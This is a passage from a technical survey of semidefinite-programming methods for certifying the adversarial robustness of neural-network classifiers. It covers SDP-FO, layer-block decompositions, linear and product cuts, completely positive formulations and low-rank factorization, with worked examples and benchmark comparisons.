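Even a full eigendecomposition is subject to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so results depend on the number format and the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. The verifier may therefore compute the bound slightly wrongly, and the deployed network may compute slightly different scores from the ideal network in the proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a complete verifier, and to build networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

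First-order SDP bounds are particularly sensitive to errors in the computed eigenvalue because it is multiplied by (N + 1)/2. With 10,000 activations, an error of 0.0001 in the eigenvalue shifts the bound by 0.5. A verifier can guard against this by subtracting a proved limit on the rounding error from the computed eigenvalue.

*Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (Hart, 2026) presents what appears to be the first formally verified SDP solver. Hart wrote a first-order solver in Rust, then directed the AI model Claude to prove it correct in Verus, a proof checker for Rust programs. The proof, almost 18,000 lines long, guarantees that when the solver stops and reports success, its answer satisfies the conditions for an optimum up to a small tolerance.

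This guarantee is weaker than a robustness certificate. The tolerance allows a slightly negative eigenvalue, and the proof treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding. The proof also doesn't show that the solver converges. The solver uses another first-order method, which computes a full eigendecomposition at every step, so it would be far too slow for the networks that SDP-FO handles.

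Robustness certificates don't require a verified solver, however. The multipliers can come from any source, so only the last two lines of the algorithm and the code that sets up the Lagrangian and the activation limits have to be trustworthy. Hart mentions a related check by Martin-Dorel and Roux that tests whether a matrix is positive semidefinite. It has a computer-checked proof of soundness but applies only to a restricted class of SDPs.

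### Results on image classifiers

Dathathri and colleagues concentrated on networks with ordinary or adversarial training rather than networks trained to be easy to certify. All the robustness results are for L-infinity perturbations. The table gives percentages of 500 test images.

| Network | Activations | ε | Clean accuracy | PGD upper bound | SDP-FO | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
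| MNIST, fully connected | about 1,000 | 0.1 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, convolutional | about 10,000 | 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | about 10,000 | 2/255 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | about 20,000 | 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

The two middle rows contain the main results, rounded in the abstract to improvements from 1% to 88% and from 6% to 40%. The smaller convolutional network has about 200,000 parameters and the larger about 2 million. The group reported no classifier results for L2 perturbations, and these numbers give little indication of how the solver would perform on them. The code's example also uses the L-infinity box, and a user who wants an L2 ball has to write the corresponding Lagrangian.

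The fully connected network in the first row is the adversarially trained one from 2018, on which the interior-point solver had certified 82%. The improvement comes from better activation limits, not the new solver. SDP-FO certified 83.0% with limits from interval arithmetic, as used in 2018, and 91.2% with limits from CROWN.

The group also ran MOSEK, which solves the SDP almost exactly, on ten images for this network. The SDP-FO bounds were worse than MOSEK's by 0.10 on average, while MOSEK's bounds were 0.80 away from the PGD values. So on this small network, most of the remaining gap came from the relaxation or weak attacks, and little came from unfinished optimization. It is unclear whether the same holds for the convolutional networks, because MOSEK could not run on them. The gap to PGD was 7 percentage points on the MNIST convolutional network and 31 on the larger CIFAR-10 one, and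 it widened further in preliminary tests on bigger networks.

Robustness to larger perturbations was also harder to certify. On an MNIST network with the smaller convolutional design, trained and tested at ε = 0.3, SDP-FO certified 43.4% of 100 images, compared with a PGD upper bound of 80.0%.

### The autoencoder test

A second experiment used a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image to a short code and a decoder network rebuilds the image from it. The group tested whether small changes to the code could spoil the rebuilt image. Each coordinate of the code could move by up to α times the standard deviation that the encoder assigned to it, so the allowed codes again formed a box. The rebuilt image had to stay within a squared Euclidean distance of 40.97 from the original. This threshold is the median squared distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit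 with a different label.

The squared distance is quadratic in the output, so SDP-FO can use it directly as the objective, while a linear program would need a linear substitute. The decoder had about 10,000 activations. On 100 images, the share that SDP-FO verified stayed close to the PGD upper bound up to α = 0.1. SDP-FO still verified half of the images at about α = 0.5, a radius 50 times larger than the one at which interval arithmetic verified half. Each run took up to seven hours, and the final eigendecomposition took about two.

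### What remained expensive

Each step of SDP-FO is fast, but the method needs many steps. The group allowed 15,000 for fully connected networks, 60,000 for convolutional networks on MNIST and 150,000 for those on CIFAR-10. With 200 Lanczos iterations per step, a full CIFAR-10 run computes 30 million products with A. The longest runs took about 15 minutes for a fully connected network and three hours for a convolutional one.

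Progress is slow partly because the objective has kinks. *Behavior of Limited Memory BFGS when Applied to Nonsmooth Functions* (2020) explains that in dual SDPs of this type, the extreme eigenvalue is often repeated at the optimum. Several eigenvectors then share that eigenvalue, and the gradient jumps as the multipliers change. This happens in the single-ReLU example, where A has two zero eigenvalues at the best multipliers.

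The solver also needed tuning. On the 2018 adversarially trained network, the gradients for the quadratic ReLU multipliers were around 1,000, but their final values were around 0.01, so the group cut the learning rate for these multipliers by a factor of ten. Convolutional networks needed a different update rule. Pushing most of κ towards zero, or fixing it at zero halfway through, sometimes improved the result.

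Each run also covers only one image and one wrong class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Beta-CROWN* that SDP-FO would need 5,400 GPU hours, or about seven months on one GPU, for 200 images with ten classes. They added that SDP-FO sometimes has trouble converging.

Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, avoid a separate run for each class. They add one variable βⱼ for each wrong class, require these variables to be 0 or 1 and to sum to 1, and minimize the correct class's score minus Σβⱼfⱼ. The minimization then selects the wrong class with the smallest margin. The products of βⱼ with the activations are quadratic, so the SDP can represent them. The method also removes neurons that are always on or always off.

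Boyer and colleagues solved these SDPs with MOSEK on a 64-core CPU, for L-infinity perturbations. On a fully connected CIFAR-100 network at ε = 0.001, the combined SDP certified 121 of 139 correctly classified images and took 35 minutes per image. A method that treated the classes separately took 26 hours for a single image. With ten classes, the benefit was less consistent. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, at ε = 0.015, the combined SDP certified 71 of 100 images, compared with 56 for the separate method, and took less than half as long. On a network with layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.026, it certified only 25 of 96 images, compared with 41 for the separate method, and was slower. Boyer and colleagues suggest speeding it up with GPU solvers and bundle methods, which combine gradients from many earlier steps. SDP-FO accepts quadratic objectives, so it could in principle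 solve the combined problem too.

### Later first-order solvers

The same approach also works for weaker relaxations. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020), Bunel, De Palma and colleagues solved a dual of the triangle relaxation with operations similar to forward and backward passes. Their bounds are also valid no matter when the solver stops. In *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021), Berrada and colleagues generalized the Lagrangian to verify probabilistic properties, allowing the multipliers to be arbitrary functions of a layer's output. DeepMind published this method and SDP-FO in one library, *jax_verify*, which it has since archived. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the library as last updated in August 2023.

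For L2 perturbations, the closest successor is LipDiff, the eigenvalue version of LipSDP. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, based it on SDP-FO and ran it on networks for ImageNet. LipSDP has no limit on the diagonal of its matrix that could replace N + 1 in the correction for a negative eigenvalue. LipDiff adds one by bounding how much each neuron can change, using the norms of all the layers before it. This limit grows quickly with depth. If each layer can stretch distances by a factor of 2, it exceeds 10¹⁸ after 30 layers. Even a tiny negative eigenvalue then makes the bound far too loose, which may explain LipDiff's poor results on deep networks in the 2025 tests by Xu and Sivaranjani.

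Within a year, branch-and-bound outperformed SDP-FO on the L-infinity benchmarks SDP-FO was known for. β-CROWN, from Wang and colleagues, splits ReLUs into on and off cases and bounds each case by bound propagation, with extra multipliers to enforce the split. Each bound is weaker than an SDP bound, but a GPU can process thousands of cases in the time SDP-FO needs for one problem. The comparison used 200 images for β-CROWN and the published figures for SDP-FO, with times given per image.

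| Network | ε | PGD upper bound | SDP-FO | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller convolutional | 0.3 | 76.5% | 43.4%, over 20 hours | 70.5%, 21 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6%, over 25 hours | 41.5%, 50 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 2/255 | 65.0% | 32.8%, over 25 hours | 46.5%, 32 seconds |

β-CROWN can also handle L2 balls, but Wang and colleagues tested only L-infinity perturbations, so these results do not show which method would do better on the ball.

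## 2020 to 2026: where the relaxation is loose, and what has been added to tighten it

SDP-FO made the 2018 relaxation faster to solve, but no solver can return a better bound than the relaxation's optimum, which can be well below the true margin on deep networks. Since 2020, several groups have worked out where this gap comes from and added constraints to reduce it. Most of these constraints make the SDP larger, so some of these groups also looked for ways to split it into smaller pieces.

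### Projection onto a hyperbola

Zhang asked when the relaxation is exact, meaning that the optimal coupling matrix is unique and has rank one. Zhang analysed a modified attack, which finds the smallest L2 change to the input that brings the last hidden layer within Euclidean distance r of a chosen target. An ordinary attack accepts any output in the half-space that favours the wrong class. A half-space is the limit of a ball as its radius goes to infinity, so the modified attack approaches the ordinary one as r grows.

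Consider a single ReLU whose input z starts at −1 and whose target output is 1. For r below 1, the output is close enough to the target once z reaches 1 − r, so the smallest change is 2 − r. In the SDP, vectors **z** and **x** replace the input and the output, and the task is to minimize ‖**z** + **e**‖, the distance from **z** to the starting point −**e**. The tip of **x** must lie within r of **e**. It must also lie in the ball with centre **z**/2 and radius ‖**z**‖/2, because ‖**x**‖² ≤ **x**·**z**. Both are possible only if

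‖**e** − **z**/2‖ − ‖**z**‖/2 ≤ r,  or equivalently  ‖2**e** − **z**‖ − ‖**z**‖ ≤ 2r.

A hyperbola is a curve on which the distances to two fixed points, the foci, differ by a constant. The foci here are the origin and 2**e**, and the allowed region ends at the branch that curves around the origin. Solving the SDP therefore means projecting the starting point onto a hyperbola. The major axis, the line through the foci, is the axis of **e**. If the projected point lies on this line, **z** has no tilt and the relaxation is exact.

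The branch opens away from the target. If the starting point is deep inside it, the nearest point on the branch is on its sides, off the axis, rather than at the tip. With r = 0.4 the nearest point is the tip, and the SDP gives the true distance of 1.6. With r = 0.8 the true distance is 1.2, but the SDP's bound is only 1.04. The SDP's solution has z = −0.28 and an output of 0.24, whereas a ReLU would return 0 for that z. Zhang's condition is that, for a positive target t and a starting value z₀, the relaxation is exact if r ≥ t or t − z₀ < t²/r. In the example it is loose for r between 0.5 and 1.

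### One layer, and why more are harder

For a full hidden layer with weight matrix W and no biases, Zhang proved exactness in two cases. One is trivial: the unperturbed image already meets the target, so the smallest change is zero. In the other, every target output tᵢ is positive, and

r < t_min/(2(1 + κ))  and  |zᵢ − tᵢ| < t_min²/(2rκ) for every neuron i.

Here zᵢ is the neuron's preactivation on the unperturbed image and t_min is the smallest target output. The number κ is ‖W‖₂² times the largest sum of absolute values in a row of (WWᵀ)⁻¹, and is large when W stretches some directions much more than others. If the rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors, κ = 1. With t_min = 1 and r = 0.2, the conditions then require each zᵢ to be within 2.5 of its target. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

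With several layers, only the trivial case carries over. To explain why, Zhang applied a second ReLU to the output of the first. The function stays the same because that output is already non-negative, but the SDP changes. Only the second ReLU's output now has to be near the target, so **x** has to lie in a hyperbolic region like the one for **z** above, rather than in a ball around **e**, and has more room to tilt. At r = 0.4, the bound falls from the exact 1.6 with one ReLU to 1.43 with two. The relaxation at this r is exact for any starting value above −1.5 with one ReLU, but only for those above −0.43 with two.

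Zhang tested the prediction on pairs of MNIST images, using one image as the input and the other to set the target. On the first layer of a convolutional network, the relaxation was exact for all 1,000 pairs at some values of r, but on two or more layers it wasn't exact for any of them.

A certificate does not need an exact relaxation, however, because any positive bound is enough. Zhang's SDP also omits preactivation bounds, which limit the tilt in deeper layers. The theorem explains where the slack comes from, but it does not determine how many images a verifier will fail to certify.

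### Nonconvex cuts and smaller input sets

The tilt can also be described algebraically. Let x be the vector of all neuron values and M the block of the coupling matrix that holds their products. For an actual input, M = xxᵀ. Positive semidefiniteness guarantees that φᵀMφ ≥ (φ·x)² for every vector φ. The relaxation drops the opposite inequality, φᵀMφ ≤ (φ·x)², which is not convex, so an SDP cannot include it directly.

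Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, approximated it with straight lines. If φ·x lies between l and u, then every real input satisfies

φᵀMφ ≤ (l + u)(φ·x) − lu.

The 2018 relaxation already uses this inequality for single neurons. Its right-hand side exceeds (φ·x)² by up to (u − l)²/4. Cutting the range from l to u into k equal pieces, each with its own line, divides this excess by k². But a real input satisfies the inequality for one piece and usually violates the others, and an SDP cannot encode the condition that at least one of them holds. Ma and Sojoudi therefore solve a linear program to look for one linear inequality that holds on every piece and excludes the SDP's current solution. They add it to the SDP, solve again and repeat. They take the vectors φ from the eigenvectors of M − xxᵀ, which point in the directions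 of greatest tilt.

They tested this on classifiers for Iris, a small data set of four measurements per flower. The perturbations were L-infinity, with radius 0.15 for networks with ten hidden layers and 0.075 for those with 15. The original SDP certified none of the flowers at either depth. With the cuts, it certified 80% at ten layers. At 15 layers, it certified 60% with five division points and 100% with 20. All the percentages are multiples of 20, so the tests may have covered only five flowers. At ten layers, the sum of the squared tilts fell only from 31 to 27, so the solutions that gave these certificates were still far from rank one.

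The bound reaches the true margin only as the numbers of pieces and rounds go to infinity, and the worst-case running time is exponential. Each direction also needs two more SDPs to find l and u. Even with these tiny inputs, processing a flower took about two and a half minutes on the ten-layer network, with more than half of that time spent on the linear programs.

Another way to shorten the ranges is to split the input set and solve a separate relaxation for each part. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that this tightens both the triangle relaxation and the SDP. For the triangle relaxation, a suitable finite partition eliminates the error. Finding the best partition into two parts is NP-hard, so they choose one that minimizes a worst-case error. For the SDP, they proved that parts of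 equal width along a given direction are best, as measured by how far the solution is from rank one.

For the two-neuron network from 2018, with both inputs between −ε and ε, the true maximum is 2ε, but the SDP's bound is 2.41ε because the vector for b can be perpendicular to **e**. Splitting the input square at b = 0 confines that vector to a ball of half the radius, centred at distance ε/2 along the **e** axis. The bound for each half is then 2.19ε, so one split removes more than half of the gap between the bound and the true maximum.

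Cutting a coordinate in half doubles the number of parts, so only a few cuts are practical on a 784-pixel image. Anderson and colleagues also ran their experiments on Iris. Their theory covers polytopes, such as the L-infinity box. An L2 ball is not a polytope, but the SDP could represent half a ball by adding limits on one coordinate.

### One small matrix for each pair of layers

The relaxation with the full coupling matrix already takes a lot of computation to solve, and adding cuts makes it take more. In 2021, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues replaced the matrix with smaller ones in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*. The constraints of the 2018 relaxation only involve products of neurons in the same layer or in consecutive layers. Batten and colleagues therefore give each pair of consecutive layers its own matrix, with rows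 for the constant 1, the neurons of layer k and the neurons of layer k + 1. Each matrix must be positive semidefinite, and neighbouring matrices must have the same entries for the layer they share.

The optimum stays the same, as the vector picture shows. The first matrix corresponds to a collection of vectors for layers 0 and 1, and the second to a collection for layers 1 and 2. If the matrices agree on layer 1, the two sets of layer-1 vectors have the same lengths and angles, so we can rotate the second collection until its layer-1 vectors coincide with those of the first. The dot products of the combined collection then fill in the missing entries of the full matrix. The general result, the chordal decomposition theorem, applies whenever the specified entries form a chordal graph, in which every cycle of four or more nodes has a shortcut. A chain of layers has no cycles, so the theorem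 applies. Xue and colleagues used the same theorem for LipSDP a year later.

For a network with four layers of 100 neurons, including the input layer, the decomposition replaces the single matrix of 401 rows with three matrices of 201 rows.

| | One matrix | Three layer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 401 | 201 each |
| Entries | 161,000 | 121,000 |
| Cube of the number of rows, summed | 64 million | 24 million |
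| Constraints | 1,200 | 11,500 |

Work that grows with the cube of the number of rows falls by a factor of 2.6. The factor increases with depth, to about 14 for ten such layers. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that each overlap requires two 101-by-101 blocks to be equal, which adds about 5,150 constraints. If a solver treated the resulting linear system as dense, factoring it would take almost 900 times as many operations as before. The saving therefore depends on how well the solver exploits the sparsity of these equations.

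Batten and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and mention merging some blocks as one way to balance it. They also propose a looser version in which neighbouring matrices need only agree on the neurons' values. In the example, this takes 200 equations instead of 10,300, but the vectors of a shared layer can then point in different directions from one block to the next.

Batten and colleagues reported that their method was about ten times faster than the 2018 SDP under L-infinity perturbations. Boyer and colleagues reran both methods in 2026 and found a larger speedup. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 100 neurons, at an L-infinity radius of 0.026, the 2018 SDP, which uses a single matrix, took 112 minutes per image, while the layer-block method took nine. With layers of 200 neurons and a radius of 0.015, the 2018 SDP took 814 minutes and the layer-block method took 15. Part of the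 difference comes from deleting neurons that are always off, a step Batten and colleagues also introduced.

The decomposition helps least when a network has one very wide layer. In an MNIST network with 100 neurons per hidden layer, the first block still has 885 rows because it contains all the pixels. An L2 ball is compatible with the decomposition because its single trace constraint involves only the inputs and so fits inside that block.

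### Triangle cuts

For a single ReLU, the SDP is usually looser than the triangle relaxation, even when the ReLU is always off. If z ranges from −4 to 0, the output is always 0, but at z = −1 the SDP's constraints on the ReLU and its input allow an output of 0.5. Batten and colleagues fixed this by adding the upper edge of each triangle, x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), to the SDP. The combined bound is never worse than the bound from either relaxation alone. When a neuron is always off, the added constraint forces its output to zero, so the verifier can remove that neuron's row and column from the SDP matrix without changing the optimum.

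Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* that the cut also enforces the preactivation limits, whereas the original SDP only limits the neurons' outputs. Since x ≥ 0, the cut implies z ≥ l, and since x ≥ z, it implies z ≤ u. The cut adds one linear inequality per unstable neuron, so it barely affects the size of the problem.

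### Products of constraints

Even with the triangle cuts, most products of two neurons appear in no linear constraint, so the next additions limit them directly. If two neurons have limits 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, then x(1 − y) ≥ 0, and replacing the product xy by its matrix entry gives a linear inequality. Other pairs of limits give three more. For example, if x = 0.1 and y = 0.5, positive semidefiniteness and the limits on the squares allow the entry for xy to lie between −0.1 and 0.2. The four product inequalities narrow this to between 0 and 0.1.

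Ma and Sojoudi had already proved that multiplying the constraint x − z ≥ 0 by itself adds nothing, because positive semidefiniteness already implies the result. In 2022, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio found in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* that products of constraints on different neurons do tighten the relaxation. Some of their cuts link consecutive layers, and others multiply one neuron's triangle cut by the output of another neuron in the same layer.

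Two consecutive layers of 100 neurons have 49,800 such products, and the four-layer example has about 159,000 in all. Adding them all makes the number of constraints grow with the square of the number of neurons, so an interior-point step takes n⁶ time. Stored in full, the solver's linear system would grow from 12 MB for the single matrix to about 230 GB. An MNIST network would need almost 870,000 product cuts for its first block alone.

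Lan and colleagues therefore add the cuts in batches. They leave out cuts that involve only one layer and add the rest starting with the largest-weight connections into each neuron, until the bound certifies the image. On MNIST networks with about 10,000 neurons, under L-infinity perturbations, the share of certified cases rose from 0% to 82%. On networks with about 1,000 neurons, it rose from 35% to 70%.

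The 2026 reruns by Boyer and colleagues were less favourable. They compared the layer blocks with and without 10% of the product cuts:

| MNIST network | L-infinity radius | Layer blocks | With 10% of the product cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine layers of 100 | 0.026 | 41 of 96, 9 minutes | 41 of 96, 62 minutes |
| Nine layers of 200 | 0.015 | 56 of 100, 15 minutes | 56 of 100, 203 minutes |

Adding the cuts multiplied the time per image by about 7 on one network and 13 on the other, without changing the number of certified images. Boyer and colleagues computed the preactivation limits with α,β-CROWN, a strong bound-propagation verifier, so the cuts may have had less room to tighten the relaxation. They also had to retrain the networks. Still, the results suggest that a small share of the product cuts can add a lot of computing time for little benefit.

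Product cuts may also be weaker for an L2 ball, because they rely on separate limits for each pixel. Even the tightest such limits describe a box around the ball that is much larger than the ball itself.

### Branch-and-bound with SDPs

In *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (2023), Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio go beyond a fixed list of linear cuts by adding a nonlinear constraint to the layer-based relaxation. This makes the problem nonconvex, so they solve a sequence of convex SDPs instead, and they prove that the result is tighter than earlier SDP bounds.

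*A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio) adds linear constraints based on eigenvectors and combines the relaxation with branching. The paper proves that the search can reduce the gap to zero.

Both papers obtain tighter bounds by solving more SDPs. β-CROWN instead relies on many weak but fast bounds. An SDP search has to explore few enough branches to make up for the extra time it spends on each one. Layer-based SDPs take minutes per image on small MNIST networks, so this is difficult unless the bounds are much tighter or the SDPs shrink as the search proceeds.

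### An exact formulation

Brown and colleagues looked for an exact convex formulation of the problem, then asked which of its constraints the existing SDPs lacked.

They write every preactivation as z = p − n, where p = ReLU(z) is the positive part and n = ReLU(−z) is the negative part. For example, z = −3 gives p = 0 and n = 3. The ReLU becomes the conditions p ≥ 0, n ≥ 0 and pn = 0. Each remaining inequality becomes an equation with a slack variable, so a ≤ 1 becomes a + s = 1 with s ≥ 0. All the variables are then non-negative.

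The coupling matrix of these variables must be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of products vvᵀ in which no vector v has a negative entry. A positive semidefinite matrix is also a sum of products vvᵀ, but its vectors may have negative entries. Ruling out negative entries is enough to make the formulation exact.

To see why, write the matrix as the sum of vₖvₖᵀ over k. Let wₖ be the entry of vₖ in the row for the constant 1, and yₖ the rest of the vector. The condition pn = 0 becomes Σ pₖnₖ = 0. No term in this sum can be negative, so every term is zero, and each vector satisfies the ReLU condition separately. For a linear equation a·y = b, Brown and colleagues include both the equation and its square. In terms of the vectors, these state that Σ wₖ(a·yₖ) = b and Σ (a·yₖ)² = b². The corner entry of the matrix gives Σ wₖ² = 1. Therefore

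Σ (a·yₖ − bwₖ)² = b² − 2b² + b² = 0,

and each vector satisfies the linear equation too, up to its scale wₖ. Dividing yₖ by wₖ gives the values of all the neurons on some allowed input. The neuron values in the matrix are a weighted average of these genuine runs of the network, with weights wₖ². An average cannot be lower than its lowest member, so the minimum equals the true robustness margin.

The problem remains as hard as before, because even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The difficulty now lies in that one condition on the matrix, rather than in the choice of on-off patterns as in an exact integer program.

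The theorem applies to polytopes and does not extend directly to an L2 ball. The trace constraint would only limit the weighted average of the runs' squared distances from x̂, so one run could lie outside the ball if the others were close enough to the centre. The bound would still be valid but could be loose.

### Requiring non-negative entries

A completely positive matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. The tractable version requires only these two properties, which define doubly nonnegative matrices. The two properties imply complete positivity for matrices with at most four rows, but not for larger ones.

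This relaxation makes many of the earlier cuts unnecessary. Brown and colleagues proved that multiplying inequalities already in the relaxation adds nothing. The product of two such inequalities is the product of their slack variables, which is an entry of the matrix and so cannot be negative.

It also includes a constraint that Lan and colleagues left out, (xᵢ − zᵢ)(xⱼ − zⱼ) ≥ 0, which requires the product nᵢnⱼ of two negative parts to be nonnegative. They dropped it because they took it to follow from positive semidefiniteness. It does when i = j, but not for two different neurons. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) is positive semidefinite but has negative off-diagonal entries.

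Brown and colleagues tested the constraints on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. Each input ranged from −1 to 0.1, an L-infinity box of radius 0.55. They compared each bound with the exact minimum from an integer program. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was often exact. Its relative error was between 243 and 51,000 without the requirement that the matrix entries be nonnegative, and between 63 and 40,000 without the squares of the network's equations.

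Those errors make SDPs look weaker than they are in practice, because the reduced versions had no preactivation bounds. The published relaxations, which do use such bounds, had much smaller errors. The SDP of Batten and colleagues and a 2022 SDP by Fazlyab and colleagues were each exact on some of the networks, while the original 2018 relaxation was never exact. All three still had median errors orders of magnitude larger than that of the doubly nonnegative relaxation.

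The networks were tiny, and the computation required grows quickly. In the four-layer example, splitting every neuron in two and adding slack variables for an L-infinity box increases the matrix from 401 rows to 1,001. The condition on the entries adds about 500,000 inequalities. Zhang and colleagues have since applied a low-rank solver to this relaxation.

### All wrong classes in one SDP

The SDP that Boyer and colleagues published in July 2026 combines most of these ideas. It has layer blocks, triangle cuts and product cuts, and it covers all the wrong classes at once. The last block also contains the variables βⱼ, which select the worst class. Some further inequalities limit the products of these variables with the neurons, and others push the selection towards the wrong class with the highest score.

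Solving one SDP instead of nine leaves time for more product cuts. Boyer and colleagues used all of the cuts on the MNIST network with layers of 100 neurons and 60% of them on the one with layers of 200. The combined SDP certified more images on the wider network, probably because of the additional cuts, since merging the classes does not tighten the bound by itself. But it took 84 minutes per image on that network and 98 on the narrower one, far longer than the layer blocks alone, and it certified fewer images on the narrower one.

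The advantage is clearer when there are many classes. On the CIFAR-100 network, at an L-infinity radius of 0.001, the layer blocks took 20 hours for one image, and the combined SDP took 35 minutes. Boyer and colleagues also merged three data sets of letters, digits, Japanese characters and clothing into one with 67 classes, and trained networks on 5, 20, 50 and 67 of those classes. At a radius of 0.01, the separate SDPs' running time rose steeply with the number of classes, while the combined SDP's stayed roughly constant.

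The other speedup comes from removing neurons that are always on. Such a neuron equals its preactivation, which is a linear function of the layer below, so the verifier can substitute that function wherever the neuron appears. If the layer below also has neurons that are always on, the substitution continues downwards. This creates products between neurons in non-consecutive layers, and the layer blocks have no entries for these products. Boyer and colleagues bound them using the limits on the two neurons. Each ReLU equation then becomes four inequalities, which makes the relaxation looser.

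They measured the effect on the network with layers of 100 neurons. The removal shortened the running time of the separate SDPs with product cuts by more than half. For the layer blocks alone, it saved more than 40% of the time when always-on neurons outnumbered unstable ones by more than two to one. For the combined SDP, it saved more than 60% when that ratio was above 1.5. The bound worsened less when more neurons were stable. On this network, however, the removal reduced the number of certificates most for the combined SDP, which helps explain its poor result.

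Boyer and colleagues suggest using the combined SDP within branch-and-bound. Each split makes more neurons stable, so the verifier could remove more of them, and the SDPs would shrink as the search went deeper.

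## 2022 to 2026: replacing the matrix by a thin factor

Most of the constraints added in the last section make an already large SDP larger. Low-rank factorization instead replaces the matrix with a smaller factor. This is possible because the best coupling matrix often has low rank, so it can be described with far fewer than n² numbers. Burer and Monteiro proposed the method for general SDPs in 2003. Chiu and Zhang applied it to neural networks in a paper posted in 2022 and published in 2023, and their main experiments used L2 perturbations.

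### The matrix as a product

Every positive semidefinite matrix X of rank at most r has the form UUᵀ, where U has r columns, so a solver can search over U instead of X. Since UUᵀ is positive semidefinite for every U, the solver doesn't have to enforce that condition. For the MNIST classifier with 200 hidden neurons and r = 10, U has 9,850 entries, while the coupling matrix has about 485,000 distinct ones. For a network of 65,000 neurons, U takes about 5 MB and the full matrix 34 GB.

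In the vector picture, each row of U is the vector of one neuron, and r is the number of dimensions in which the vectors can point. Chiu and Zhang choose the axes so that **e**, the vector for the constant 1, is (1, 0, …, 0). The first column of U then holds the neurons' values, and the other r − 1 columns hold their tilts. If a neuron has value x and tilt **v**, and its preactivation has value z and tilt **w**, the ReLU equation becomes

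x(x − z) + **v**·(**v** − **w**) = 0.

However, the factored problem is no longer convex. Reversing the sign of every tilt leaves UUᵀ unchanged, so both versions of U are feasible, but their average has no tilt and usually violates the ReLU equations. A solver that lowers the objective step by step can stop at a local minimum, where no small change helps but a better solution exists elsewhere.

### Between the exact problem and the SDP

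Let φᵣ be the smallest score difference when the coupling matrix may have rank at most r. With r = 1 every vector lies on the axis of **e**, so φ₁ is the true robustness margin. Each extra dimension gives the vectors more freedom, and at r = n + 1 the rank limit has no effect, which gives the 2018 SDP:

φ₁ ≥ φ₂ ≥ … ≥ φₙ₊₁.

Every φᵣ is therefore a lower bound on the margin, at least as tight as the SDP's. Computing φᵣ requires the global minimum, which is NP-hard to find in general for small r. A local solution is only a feasible point, so its score difference is an upper bound on φᵣ and does not certify robustness. With r = 1, a local solver is an attack, like PGD.

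Chiu and Zhang get a proof from the multipliers that the solver returns along with U. All the problems in the family have the same dual, because the rank limit doesn't appear in it. Any multipliers with the right signs therefore give the corrected lower bound from the background section,

z₀ + R²·min(0, λ_min(S)),

where z₀ is the multiplier for the 1 in the top left corner of X, S is the dual matrix, and R² limits the sum of X's diagonal entries. At a local solution, z₀ equals that solution's own score difference. If S has no negative eigenvalue, the local solution is a global one and its value is a proved bound.

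The best bound the shared dual can give is φₙ₊₁, the SDP's optimum. φ₂ may be closer to the true margin, but these multipliers cannot certify the difference.

### A local solution and the way out of it

A network with one input and one neuron shows all of this. Let a range from −1 to 1, let x = ReLU(a), and let the score difference be 1.5 + a − 3x. The score difference is 1.5 at a = 0 and falls steadily on both sides, to 0.5 at a = −1 and −0.5 at a = 1. The classifier is not robust, because the score difference can be negative, but an attack that starts at a negative a stops at a = −1 and finds only 0.5.

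The multipliers at that point are 0.5 for the constraint a² ≤ 1 and 3 for the ReLU equation x² = ax. Multiplying out confirms that

1.5 + a − 3x = 0.5 + q + 0.5(1 − a²) − 3(x² − ax),

where q = 0.5(1 + a)² − 3x(1 + a) + 3x². For allowed inputs the third term is non-negative and the last is zero, so the score difference is at least 0.5 + q. If q could never be negative, the value 0.5 would be a proved bound. But q is −1 at a = x = 1. The matrix S, which represents q in terms of 1, a and x, has a smallest eigenvalue of −0.345. Since 1 + a² + x² is at most 3, we can take R² = 3, and the bound is 0.5 − 3 × 0.345 = −0.54. This is valid and already close to the true minimum of −0.5.

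The negative eigenvalue also indicates how to improve the solution. In one dimension, a can only get from −1 to 1 through 0, where the score difference rises to 1.5. With a second dimension, the vector **a** can swing around a half-circle instead. When **a** makes an angle θ with **e**, its value is cos θ, and the relaxation allows x to be as large as (cos θ + 1)/2. The score difference is then

1.5 + cos θ − 1.5(cos θ + 1) = −0.5 cos θ,

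which falls steadily from 0.5 to −0.5 as θ goes from 180 degrees to zero. Halfway round, the value of a is 0 and that of x is 0.5, which no real input produces. At the end both vectors lie on the axis again, at the true worst case a = x = 1.

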